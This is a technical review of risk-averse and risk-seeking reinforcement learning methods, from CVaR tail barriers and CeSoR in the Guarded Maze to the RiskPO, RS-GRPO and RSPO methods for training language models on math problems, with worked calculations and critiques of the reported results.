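Discarding so many episodes slows training, but which episodes are discarded matters more. Early in training, an agent may stumble on a good strategy a few times. Those episodes have high returns, so the agent discards them and never learns what it did right. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this blindness to success. Some of the discarded returns are high only because of luck, but *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) argues that others probably come from better actions, especially early in training.

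### Tail barriers

A policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. Barriers arise easily when rewards come in fixed amounts. An agent that gets one point for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise has a 0.9-tail barrier if it fails nine times out of ten.

When the share β of episodes that end with the same low return is larger than α, the CVaR gradient vanishes. The α-quantile then equals that low return, so failed episodes don't fall below it, and successful episodes lie above it and don't contribute to the gradient. This is true of the objective itself as well as its sample estimate. For example, if the success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the worst 5% of episodes are still all failures, so CVaR at α = 0.05 doesn't change. It starts to rise only when the success rate passes 95%.

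An unusual batch could still let the agent escape. With β = 0.25, a batch of 400 contains about 100 failures on average. The gradient can differ from zero only if a batch has fewer than 20 failures, because the estimated quantile then lies above the barrier. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the number of episodes in a batch. For α = 0.05, β = 0.25, N = 400 and a million steps, the probability is below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches make the bound smaller still, because they estimate the quantile more accurately.

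The proof assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, so the next batch comes from the same distribution. Adam, a common optimiser, also uses momentum from earlier gradients, which keeps the policy moving for a while. In experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, this momentum did not overcome the barrier. They explain that the earlier gradients had encouraged the behaviour that caused the barrier. An entropy bonus would also keep the policy moving, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

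If the failures have slightly different returns, the gradient no longer vanishes. But the agent learns only from differences between bad episodes, so it may learn to fail less badly without learning to succeed.

### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small simulated maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and gets 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes points from the agent. The number taken has an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, so the agent loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard each time it uses this path. The long path avoids the guard, but the agent loses more than 6.4 points to the extra steps. The short path therefore has the higher mean return, although the long path has the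 higher CVaR.

They trained each agent for 250 steps of 400 episodes. CeSoR is their own method.

| Agent | Learned behaviour | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | takes the short path | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | avoids the guard but never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | takes the long path | 2 | −7 |

The CVaR agent had a better CVaR than the ordinary agent, but only by giving up on reaching the target. An agent that learned the whole distribution of future returns and trained for CVaR had the same two scores, both −32, so the problem isn't limited to policy gradients.

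At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. The CVaR agent learned to avoid the short path, and the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th batch. But no long-path episode was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path. After about ten training steps, the worst 5% in most batches contained only episodes that reached neither the guard nor the target. These all returned −32, which made the gradient zero.

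Starting from an agent already trained on the mean did not help, because that agent favoured the short path.

### CeSoR

CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimisation) adds two parts to the CVaR gradient. The first is a risk schedule that starts at α = 1, the ordinary mean objective, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. This lets the agent learn from its successes early on. In a 250-step run with a target of 0.05, for example, α is 0.525 after 100 steps and reaches 0.05 after 200.

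The second part samples hard conditions more often. In the maze, a sampler controls how likely the guard is to appear and how much it charges on average. After each batch, the sampler moves its settings towards the conditions in the episodes with the lowest returns. One fifth of the episodes keep the original settings, in case other conditions become harder as the agent changes. Once the agent avoids the guarded zone, the settings no longer affect its return, and they gradually drift back to their original values.

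Greenberg and colleagues also tested each part alone. With only the sampler, the agent was as blind to success as the standard CVaR agent. With only the schedule, the agent learned from long-path episodes but still preferred the short path. By the time α was low enough to make the guard unattractive, the agent no longer tried the long path. Mead and colleagues likewise object that a gradual schedule may leave the agent stuck at the best risk-neutral policy if the best risk-averse policy is very different.

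Greenberg and colleagues explain that the schedule lets the agent see good strategies while the sampler keeps it risk-averse. Their explanation of the sampler's role is incomplete. CeSoR corrects for the changed conditions by weighting each episode by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. With exact ratios, sampling more guards makes the gradient less noisy but leaves its average unchanged, so it can't make the objective more risk-averse. However, CeSoR keeps the ratios between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which can give episodes with very large guard penalties more than their true weight. The lower noise may also have been enough to change the result. The experiments do not separate these effects.

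CeSoR also did well in two other simulations, both with α = 0.01. In a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR agent did worse in this game than the agent trained on the mean, even when measured by CVaR. In the other simulation, agents allocated servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent did learn, but it kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR usually ran five and added more when demand peaked, which lowered the average cost by 33% and the CVaR of cost by 17%. Even when extreme pessimism doesn't stop an agent from learning, it can therefore make the agent so cautious that its costs rise.

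The published error bars for CeSoR cover variation between test episodes rather than between training runs, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds. CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

### Why moderate pessimism can still learn

Under Wang weighting, successful episodes always keep some weight, so any change in the success rate changes the objective. Suppose 90% of episodes fail with the same return and the other 10% succeed. The table gives the total weight of the successful episodes and the strength of the exact gradient for raising the success rate, relative to the gradient under the mean objective. The last column gives the relative gradient strength when the success rate is 1%.

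| Objective | Weight of the successful tenth | Relative gradient, 10% succeed | Relative gradient, 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wang, η = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Wang, η = 1 | 0.011 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Wang, η = 2 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets almost half the usual signal from its successes at η = 0.5, but only about a hundredth at η = 2. If only two returns were possible, a larger learning rate could compensate, because the noise in the estimate shrinks along with the signal. But in most tasks failures also differ in return, and pessimism magnifies those differences. A point of return at the 5th percentile counts about 4 times as much as one at the 90th when η = 0.5, and about 350 times as much when η = 2, so the agent learns almost entirely to make its failures less bad. This is consistent with the results of Markowitz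 and colleagues, who found that a broad range of moderate η worked, up to the point where the agent neglected its good episodes.

The C3PO algorithm may be less prone to blindness than the exact objective because it weights advantages. Failed episodes have negative advantages if the baseline is above their return, and discouraging failures makes success more likely even if the successful episodes have almost no weight. With the mean return as baseline and a success rate of 10%, the average signal would be 0.44 of its usual strength at η = 0.5 and 0.12 at η = 2. At η = 2, nearly all of this signal comes from the failures, which show the agent what to avoid but not what works.

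Moderate pessimism would also be enough to favour the long path in the Guarded Maze. The test scores and the distribution of the guard's payment imply a Wang value at η = 0.5 of about −5 for the short path and about 0 for the long one, compared with −32 for staying away from both. Greenberg and colleagues did not test Wang weighting, so it is unknown whether an agent would learn the long path this way.

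### Learning from the discarded episodes

Later methods try to optimise CVaR while learning from every episode. Mead and colleagues count any return above a cap as equal to the cap. They prove that maximising the mean capped return gives the best CVaR policy if the cap equals the α-quantile of that policy's returns. In the Guarded Maze, a cap of about −5 would make a successful long-path episode score 27 points more than a failure, so even one success would provide a gradient.

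The right cap is usually unknown, so the agent estimates it from recent batches. For an agent behind a tail barrier, the estimate would fall to the shared low return, making all the capped returns equal again. To avoid this, Mead and colleagues set a minimum cap slightly above the value of a policy that does nothing.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the observation that caution often matters in only a few states. A driver on an empty road can behave like a risk-neutral one. Their policy is a mixture:

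π(a | s) = m(s) × π′(a | s) + (1 − m(s)) × πₙ(a | s).

Here πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and m(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The agent trains πₙ on all its stored experience and uses the CVaR gradient to train π′ and m. Because πₙ already reaches the goal fairly often, fewer episodes end in identical failures.

Luo and colleagues tested this in a modified maze, where one square on the short path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30 to the reward. The standard CVaR agent had a gradient of zero most of the time and failed to learn a reasonable policy. The mixture agent learned the cautious path, but it had a large head start because they gave it the best risk-neutral policy. That policy already agrees with the cautious one along most of the long path, so the agent mainly had to change its choice near the start.

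In the other tasks, the agent had to learn πₙ during training. On LunarLander, where landing on the right adds noise to the reward, the mixture agent landed on the left more often than an ordinary agent and had a comparable final return. On modified versions of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, the mixture agent moved away from the noisy side, while the standard CVaR agent stayed near the start. The standard CVaR agent learned a cautious policy on InvertedPendulum, a balancing task. In the driving game, averaged over ten seeds, the mixture agent beat the standard CVaR agent, and CeSoR did slightly better than both.

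The mixture should help less if caution requires different actions in most states.

Luo and Delage replace part of the CVaR objective with the average of the quantiles below α, which has the same value. This helps because a critic can learn quantiles step by step from all episodes. For each episode, the agent draws a quantile level between 0 and α, then adjusts it after every reward. A disappointing reward raises the level, so the critic evaluates the next actions less cautiously. This resembles the best policy in the earlier two-step game, which was to gamble after a bad start, but here the policy itself depends only on the current state.

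Since the two forms of the objective are equal, the exact gradient of their sum would also vanish behind a tail barrier. The method presumably gets past barriers because its critic evaluates individual steps and only approximates the quantiles. Luo and Delage leave open whether these updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. They suggest gradually removing the quantile term, so that training ends with the ordinary CVaR gradient.

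The experiments compared the methods on three tasks with ten seeds each and batches of 20 episodes. In each task, one region adds noise to the reward without changing its mean.

| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | LunarLander, α = 0.2 | InvertedPendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | no reasonable policy | slower to reach a high return | cautious, but learns slowly |
| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than the standard method | faster than the standard method |
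| Return capping | high return, but not cautious in every run | high return, but less cautious | high return, but often enters the noisy region |
| Quantile gradients | high return and cautious | high return, almost always lands on the quiet side | high return and cautious |

Quantile gradients did best overall, even though return capping had the ideal cap in the maze. But Luo and Delage ran all the methods without PPO's repeated steps on each batch. Mead and colleagues used those steps, so return capping might do better in its original form. Luo and Delage also left out HalfCheetah and Ant because agents there could earn high returns while wandering near the start. This makes the earlier results for mixture policies on those robots harder to interpret as evidence of caution.

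### Optimistic exploration for a cautious goal

An agent with a cautious goal may still need to explore optimistically, because it can't find the safest policy without trying actions whose risks it doesn't yet know. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) add optimistic exploration to an agent that learns the distribution of future returns for every action.

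The agent lowers the estimated CDF by c/√n, but not below zero, where c is a constant and n is the number of times it has tried the action in that state. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the highest possible return. The agent then picks the action with the highest CVaR under the adjusted distribution.

Suppose an action has returned 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the highest possible return is 20, and c = 1. Without the adjustment, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. After 16 tries, the adjustment lowers the CDF by 0.25, which leaves a probability of 0.25 for a return of 0, 0.5 for 10 and 0.25 for 20, so the adjusted CVaR is 5. After 1,600 tries, the adjustment lowers the CDF by only 0.025, and the adjusted CVaR is 0.5. The agent is therefore more inclined to choose the action when it has little data on it than after many tries.

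Optimistic Wang weighting differs from the optimism of Keramati and colleagues because it keeps favouring high returns even when the agent knows well how likely each return is. Its poor results in Safety Gym are therefore not evidence against their approach.

They tested their method in three simulations with α = 0.25. In the first, an agent moves along a chain of 25 states and decides at each one whether to replace a machine. Replacing it ends the episode, at a cost that falls along the chain. In the last state, keeping the machine is cheaper on average but much riskier, so the best CVaR policy is to wait until then and replace it. An agent that explores at random rarely gets that far, because one replacement ends the episode. The optimistic agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR.

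It also learned faster than two agents with random exploration in a simulation of HIV treatment. For type 1 diabetes, Keramati and colleagues chose the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. They also counted the training episodes in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low.

| Simulated patient | Severe episodes with random exploration | Severe episodes with optimistic exploration |
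|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Keramati and colleagues suggest that the optimistic agent had fewer severe episodes because it learned a safe policy sooner. They still recommend the method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, because it does not prevent the agent from trying a dangerous action.

Luo and colleagues prove that the adjusted estimates converge and remain optimistic when the agent evaluates a fixed policy in a finite environment, but their proofs don't cover learning a better policy. Another weakness is the rule of choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step. They cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this rule does not produce the best policy for either the whole return or risk applied step by step. When Luo and colleagues used the rule on LunarLander without the added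 optimism, the agent failed to learn a reasonable policy.

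## Does pessimism or optimism explore better when language models are trained?

Two papers from 2025 give opposite answers. Ren and colleagues report that a risk-averse method, RiskPO, makes a language model explore more. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a risk-seeking method, RS-GRPO, does so. Much of the conflict arises because the two methods apply their risk preferences to different distributions.

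### Training on checked answers

Both papers train models mainly on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each answer is an episode, with a return of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which works without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of each answer is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

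Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, and the updates use PPO's clipping. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with success rate p. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves each question 20% of the time. The first model's pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%, while the second's are 20% and 97%.

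Pass@k at large k is a common measure of exploration because it counts questions that the model solves only occasionally. Several groups have observed that GRPO raises pass@1 but concentrates probability on a few kinds of solution, so pass@k stagnates or drops below its level before GRPO training. Jiang and colleagues start from this problem.

### How RiskPO works

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a risk measure has just two values to rank, so Ren and colleagues combine questions into bundles. The model writes ten answers to each of five questions. The algorithm shuffles these answers into ten bundles, each with one answer per question, using each answer once. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5.

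The Mixed Value-at-Risk weights described earlier (1.5, 1 and 0) then apply to bundles ranked by score. To separate the worst and best fifths from the rest, the algorithm keeps running estimates of the 20% and 80% quantiles, q₂₀ and q₈₀. After each batch, it updates the first by

q₂₀ ← q₂₀ + γ × (0.2 − share of bundles scoring below q₂₀),

where γ is a small step size. If 30% of the bundles score below the current estimate, the estimate falls by 0.1γ. The rule for q₈₀ is the same with 0.8 in place of 0.2.

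The advantage of a bundle with score R is

A = −1.5 (q₂₀ − R)⁺ + (R − q₂₀)⁺ − (R − q₈₀)⁺ − (q₈₀ − q₂₀).

If the model gets half of its answers right, q₂₀ is 2 and q₈₀ is 3, which gives these values:

| Bundle score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | −4 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |

All five answers in a bundle share its advantage, so a correct answer bundled with four wrong ones gets −2.5, while a wrong answer bundled with three correct ones gets 0. Good answers can be told from bad ones only by averaging over many bundles. But a question that the model gets wrong ten times out of ten still produces an update, whereas under GRPO it would produce none.

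### RiskPO's results

The main experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage. DAPO modifies GRPO by loosening the upper clipping limit and skipping questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Test | GRPO | DAPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| AMC | 56.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| MATH500 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
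| Minerva | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Olympiad | 39.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 40.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |

The two AIME tests have only 30 problems each, so RiskPO's lead over DAPO is one problem on the first and two on the second. Those three problems account for 60% of its lead in the average. Ren and colleagues also averaged over repeated answers to the AIME problems, which is more reliable, and RiskPO still beat GRPO. It also beat GRPO by about one point on programming tasks and on geometry problems with diagrams.

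The RiskPO paper compares its method with GRPO on AMC, MATH500, Minerva and Olympiad, using pass@1, pass@8 and pass@16. RiskPO's lead grew with the number of attempts. The paper concludes that the model acquired new solution strategies, but training could also have made rare existing ones more probable. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell, because the model might have found the same solutions in a thousand attempts before this training.

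On two easier tests, the full method averaged 68.25% and GRPO averaged 66.55%. Without extra weight on the worst fifth, the method's average fell to 67.2%. It was 66.65% with bundles of ten and 65.8%, below GRPO, with single questions.

A risk-seeking version, with extra weight on the best bundles and none on the worst, did better for the first 50 steps. After that, its score on one of the tests rose from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version's score rose from 52% to 56%.

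### Do the bundles favour hard questions?

Ren and colleagues attribute these results to RiskPO's emphasis on hard questions. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, casts doubt on this explanation.

Each of the five places in a bundle holds a randomly chosen question and one answer to it. That answer is correct with probability p̄, the model's average success rate, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. If the questions are independent, as in the paper's objective, the bundle score is binomial with five trials and success probability p̄. Every risk measure of the score then depends on the model only through p̄, and any measure that increases with p̄ has the same gradient as the mean reward, up to a positive factor.

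In the example with q₂₀ = 2 and q₈₀ = 3, a correct answer gets on average 0.84 more than a wrong answer to the same question. This difference depends only on the other four answers in the bundle, so it is the same for a question the model solves 10% of the time and one it solves 90% of the time.

The risk-seeking version also gives 0.84 at this success rate. Averaged over many batches, both versions update the model in the same direction, and at this success rate by the same amount. The measured difference between them must therefore come from something else, such as the average level of the advantages, the noise from the other answers in a bundle, or clipping. The comparison with GRPO is further complicated because RiskPO clips the probability ratio of a whole answer, while GRPO clips the ratio of each word.

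One of the training curves is hard to reconcile with this. RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward throughout training, yet RiskPO did much better in the lower tail. For independent random bundles, equal means imply equal tails. The result would make sense if the tail consisted of questions with low average success, but Ren and colleagues do not explain how they measured the tail for GRPO.

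A method that is pessimistic across questions would rank the questions by average success, as *Train Hard, Fight Easy* ranks the tasks of a meta-learning agent.

### How RS-GRPO works

Jiang and colleagues apply the exponential utility described earlier to each question separately, with a positive β. As β grows from zero, the objective moves from the mean reward towards the best reward that the model can reach on each question. The advantage of an answer with reward r becomes

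A = (1/β) × ( e^(βr) / group mean of e^(βr) − 1 ).

This formula replaces GRPO's advantage and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, because dividing can bias the update.

This example uses β = 4, so e^(βr) is 54.6 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The last two columns give the average absolute value of the advantage per answer.

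| Success rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Average size, β = 4 | Average size, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.90 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.03 | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The neutral objective treats the two questions alike, while RS-GRPO learns almost eight times as much from the hard one.

A larger β does not always strengthen the signal from a rare success. In a group of 16 answers with one correct, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.94 with the neutral objective, 2.14 at β = 2, 2.89 at β = 4 and 1.87 at β = 8. A group also needs at least one correct answer to provide this signal. The experiments left out questions whose answers were all wrong, and a question with a success rate of 1% produces a correct answer in only about 15% of groups.

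### The bandit experiment

Jiang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model resembles an agent that starts near a mediocre solution. They illustrated this with a bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The highest reward peak is 1.0 and another is 0.6, and the initial policy was concentrated on the lower peak. The agent stayed there when β was below 4 and found the higher peak when β was 4 or more.

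Three lemmas describe a single update. The first is that an ordinary policy-gradient step can make the best action less likely. The second is that a risk-seeking step always makes that action more likely if β is large enough. The third is that raising β beyond some point makes this improvement smaller.

An example with three actions shows all three effects. Their rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, and their probabilities are 1%, 90% and 9%. The mean reward is 0.55, so the best action has an advantage of 0.45 and the middle one only 0.05. But an ordinary gradient step changes each action's logit by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0045 for the best action and 0.045 for the middle one. The best action therefore loses probability to the middle one. The table gives the first-order change in the log-probability of the best action, per unit of learning rate.

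| β | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −0.032 | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.097 | +0.056 | +0.018 |

The proof of the second lemma guarantees an improvement when β is at least (1/Δ) × log(1/π*), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards and π* is the probability of the best action. Here that threshold is about 11.5, though β = 4 is already enough for an improvement.

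The trap depends on the kind of update. In their entropy theorem, Ren and colleagues assume a natural-gradient step, which adds each action's advantage directly to its logit. The best action then always gains probability, even with the neutral objective.

The trap also needs an intermediate reward, but every reward in Jiang and colleagues' language-model experiments was 0 or 1. For a question with success rate p, the RS-GRPO advantage of an answer with reward r is then (r − p) times a factor that is the same for every answer to that question. Changing β can therefore change how much the model learns from each question relative to the others, but not which answers it reinforces. The bandit illustrates what RS-GRPO could do with graded rewards.

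### RS-GRPO's results

They trained five models on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six tests with β = 2, in per cent.

| Model and training set | GRPO, pass@1 | RS-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | RS-GRPO, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 | 26.4 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
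| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 27.7 | 30.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

The gains in pass@32 are fairly consistent, although the table has no error bars for variation between training runs. Pass@1 rose in four of these five cases.

In tests with up to 1,024 attempts per question, GRPO did worse than the untrained model for several of the five models once k exceeded 256. RS-GRPO did better than the untrained model in those cases, except for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These runs used β = 8, while the table above used β = 2, so one setting may not produce both results.

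Jiang and colleagues tested β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. A higher β increased the share of training problems the model had solved at least once, but the average training reward rose more slowly. The best compromise was β = 2. They also tried lowering β during training, switching to the mean objective partway through, and setting β by the difficulty of each question. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2.

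They then compared the two 7B models question by question. For 8% of the questions, the success rate rose from zero with GRPO to at most 40% with RS-GRPO, and for 3% the reverse happened. For another 3%, accuracy fell from 100% with GRPO to between 60% and 100% with RS-GRPO, and for 1% the reverse happened. RS-GRPO is slightly less reliable on easy questions but solves more of the hard ones, as expected from its advantages.

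### Attempts and questions

With rewards of 0 and 1, optimism across attempts is the same thing as pessimism across questions. For a question with success rate p, the RS-GRPO objective is

(1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)).

For positive β, this is a concave function of p, so raising a low success rate adds more to the objective than raising a high one by the same amount. Suppose one model solves each of two questions half the time, and another solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their mean rewards are equal, but at β = 4 the first model scores 0.83 and the second 0.72. The first model also scores higher on pass@k, which is concave in p too.

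The next table gives the slope of each objective at three success rates, which measures how strongly training favors improving on a question. For GRPO, it gives the corresponding factor in the update, and for RiskPO, the average factor when the model gets half of its answers right. Only the ratios within a row matter, since the learning rate can rescale the whole row.

| Objective | Solved 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
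|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, with division by the standard deviation | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| RiskPO, bundles of five | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| RS-GRPO, β = 2 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| RS-GRPO, β = 4 | 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Pass@4 | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Exponential utility, β = −4 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The last row is pessimistic across attempts, and it concentrates on questions that the model already solves nearly every time. Ren and colleagues say they want the opposite from risk aversion, namely more learning from hard questions. RS-GRPO achieves this by being optimistic across attempts. RiskPO is pessimistic across random bundles of questions, which turns out to be neutral about the individual questions.

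The table also helps explain why two papers seem to disagree about entropy. Ren and colleagues infer from their theorem that a risk-seeking objective should make entropy collapse faster. Jiang and colleagues found the lowest entropy at β = 0, though entropy didn't rise steadily with β. For a single question with rewards of 0 and 1, β multiplies the change in entropy by the factor in the table. On easy questions, correct answers tend to be the likely ones, so learning from them lowers entropy, but at β = 4 entropy falls at about a quarter of the neutral rate. On hard questions, the likely answers are often wrong, so the extra learning there can raise entropy.

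The two kinds of risk are no longer equivalent when rewards take more than two values, because optimism across attempts then also favours a wide spread of rewards on the same question. A robot in Safety Gym has graded returns and meets each random layout only once, so Markowitz and colleagues mix both kinds of risk when they rank single episodes. To the extent that hard layouts caused the worst episodes, their pessimism and the optimism of RS-GRPO both focus training on situations the agent handles badly.

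### Training directly for pass@k

In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) train directly for pass@k and for max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. The obvious method gives all k answers in a group the reward of the best one. This reinforces a wrong answer whenever it appears beside a correct one, which they call hitchhiking. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but it becomes noisier as k grows.

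RSPO calculates each answer's own contribution instead. For pass@k, the gradient is the mean of

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × r × S,

where S is the score of the answer. Wrong answers get no weight, and correct ones get less as p rises. Zhang and colleagues explain this by opportunity cost. A model that solves a question half the time fails ten times in a row with a probability below 0.1%, so at k = 10 there is almost nothing left to gain there, and probability is better spent elsewhere.

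RSPO estimates (1 − p)^(k−1) without bias from a group of n answers, c of which are correct. For each correct answer, it computes the fraction of all sets of k − 1 other answers that contain no correct answer. With n = 16 and k = 4, a single correct answer gets a weight of 4. If half the answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about 0.49, and if 14 or more are correct, the weight is zero.

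For max@k, an answer's weight is k times the average amount by which it would raise the best reward of k − 1 others. In the earlier batch with returns of 0, 4, 6 and 10, and with k = 2, the best episode would improve on the others by 10, 6 and 4, so its weight is 2 × 6.67 = 13.3. The four weights, in order of return, are 0, 2.7, 5.3 and 13.3. After centring, these are exactly 4/3 times the coefficients that the order-statistic estimator gives for w(p) = p², and the factor of 4/3 corrects that estimator's small-batch bias.

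Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on competition mathematics with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8. RSPO beat the shared-reward method throughout, which got worse as k increased. Pass@k tended to be highest for the model trained with that value of k. On AIME 2024, for example, the run with k = 1 had the best pass@1 and the run with k = 8 had the best pass@8. Entropy was higher at larger k. The same patterns appeared with a 7B model and on two test sets published after the base model.

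### The effect of the baseline

Jiang and colleagues tested three other pass@k methods on the 1.5B model, all with k = 4. Walder and Karkhanis's method uses the same weights as RSPO, apart from a constant factor of k, when rewards are 0 or 1. Mahdavi and colleagues' method has the same average gradient across questions but subtracts a baseline, so wrong answers get negative advantages.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
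|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| Walder and Karkhanis, no negative advantages | 16.7 | 36.6 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, with negative advantages | 20.4 | 42.3 |
| RS-GRPO, β = 2 | 21.3 | 42.0 |

The version without negative advantages did worse than GRPO even on pass@32, and its entropy collapsed quickly. This is not clearly a failed replication of RSPO, because the two experiments compared against different methods. Zhang and colleagues compared RSPO with a plain policy gradient and a shared-reward method, neither of which subtracts a baseline as GRPO does.

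Adding the baseline raised pass@32 by 5.7 points, more than RS-GRPO's 4.5-point gain over GRPO on the same model. On the 7B model with the same training data, the method of Mahdavi and colleagues had a higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO (51.0% against 48.3%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2% against 28.6%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher pass@1 of their RS-GRPO to the signal it keeps on easy questions, where the pass@4 signal nearly vanishes.

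Wu and colleagues' quantile advantage estimation changes only the baseline in GRPO, replacing the mean of the group's rewards with their K-quantile, usually with K = 0.4. Since the rewards are 0 or 1, so is the quantile. If at most 60% of the answers are correct, the baseline is 0 and the model learns only from its correct answers. Above 60%, the baseline is 1 and the model learns only from its incorrect answers. About 80% of all answers have an advantage of zero.

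The quantile method's objective is not risk-sensitive, even though it uses a quantile. On a question with a success rate of 10%, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of 3 and a wrong one −0.33, while the quantile method gives them 3.33 and 0. The gap between correct and wrong answers is 3.33 under both methods, so in large groups the average first step is the same.

Even so, the change raised an 8B model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%, while pass@16 hardly moved, from 71.2% to 71.6%. The gains in pass@1 on AIME 2025 and AMC were smaller, at 2.2 and 0.9 points. The effect seems to depend partly on clipping. With an upper clipping limit of 0.28, ignoring only failures on hard questions gave nearly the full benefit, but with a limit of 0.2, ignoring successes on easy questions mattered more.

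### A direct comparison

Neither Ren and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested the other's method, and Jiang and colleagues did not try negative values of β. In 2026, Xu and colleagues compared their own remedy for entropy collapse with five alternatives, none of which were risk-sensitive.

A fair test would train one model on one set of problems with β at −4, 0 and 4, subtract the same kind of baseline in every run, and repeat each run with several seeds. With rewards of 0 and 1, this would test risk across attempts and risk across questions together. Separating them requires a graded reward, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used for max@k, where a correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1 depending on how short it is.
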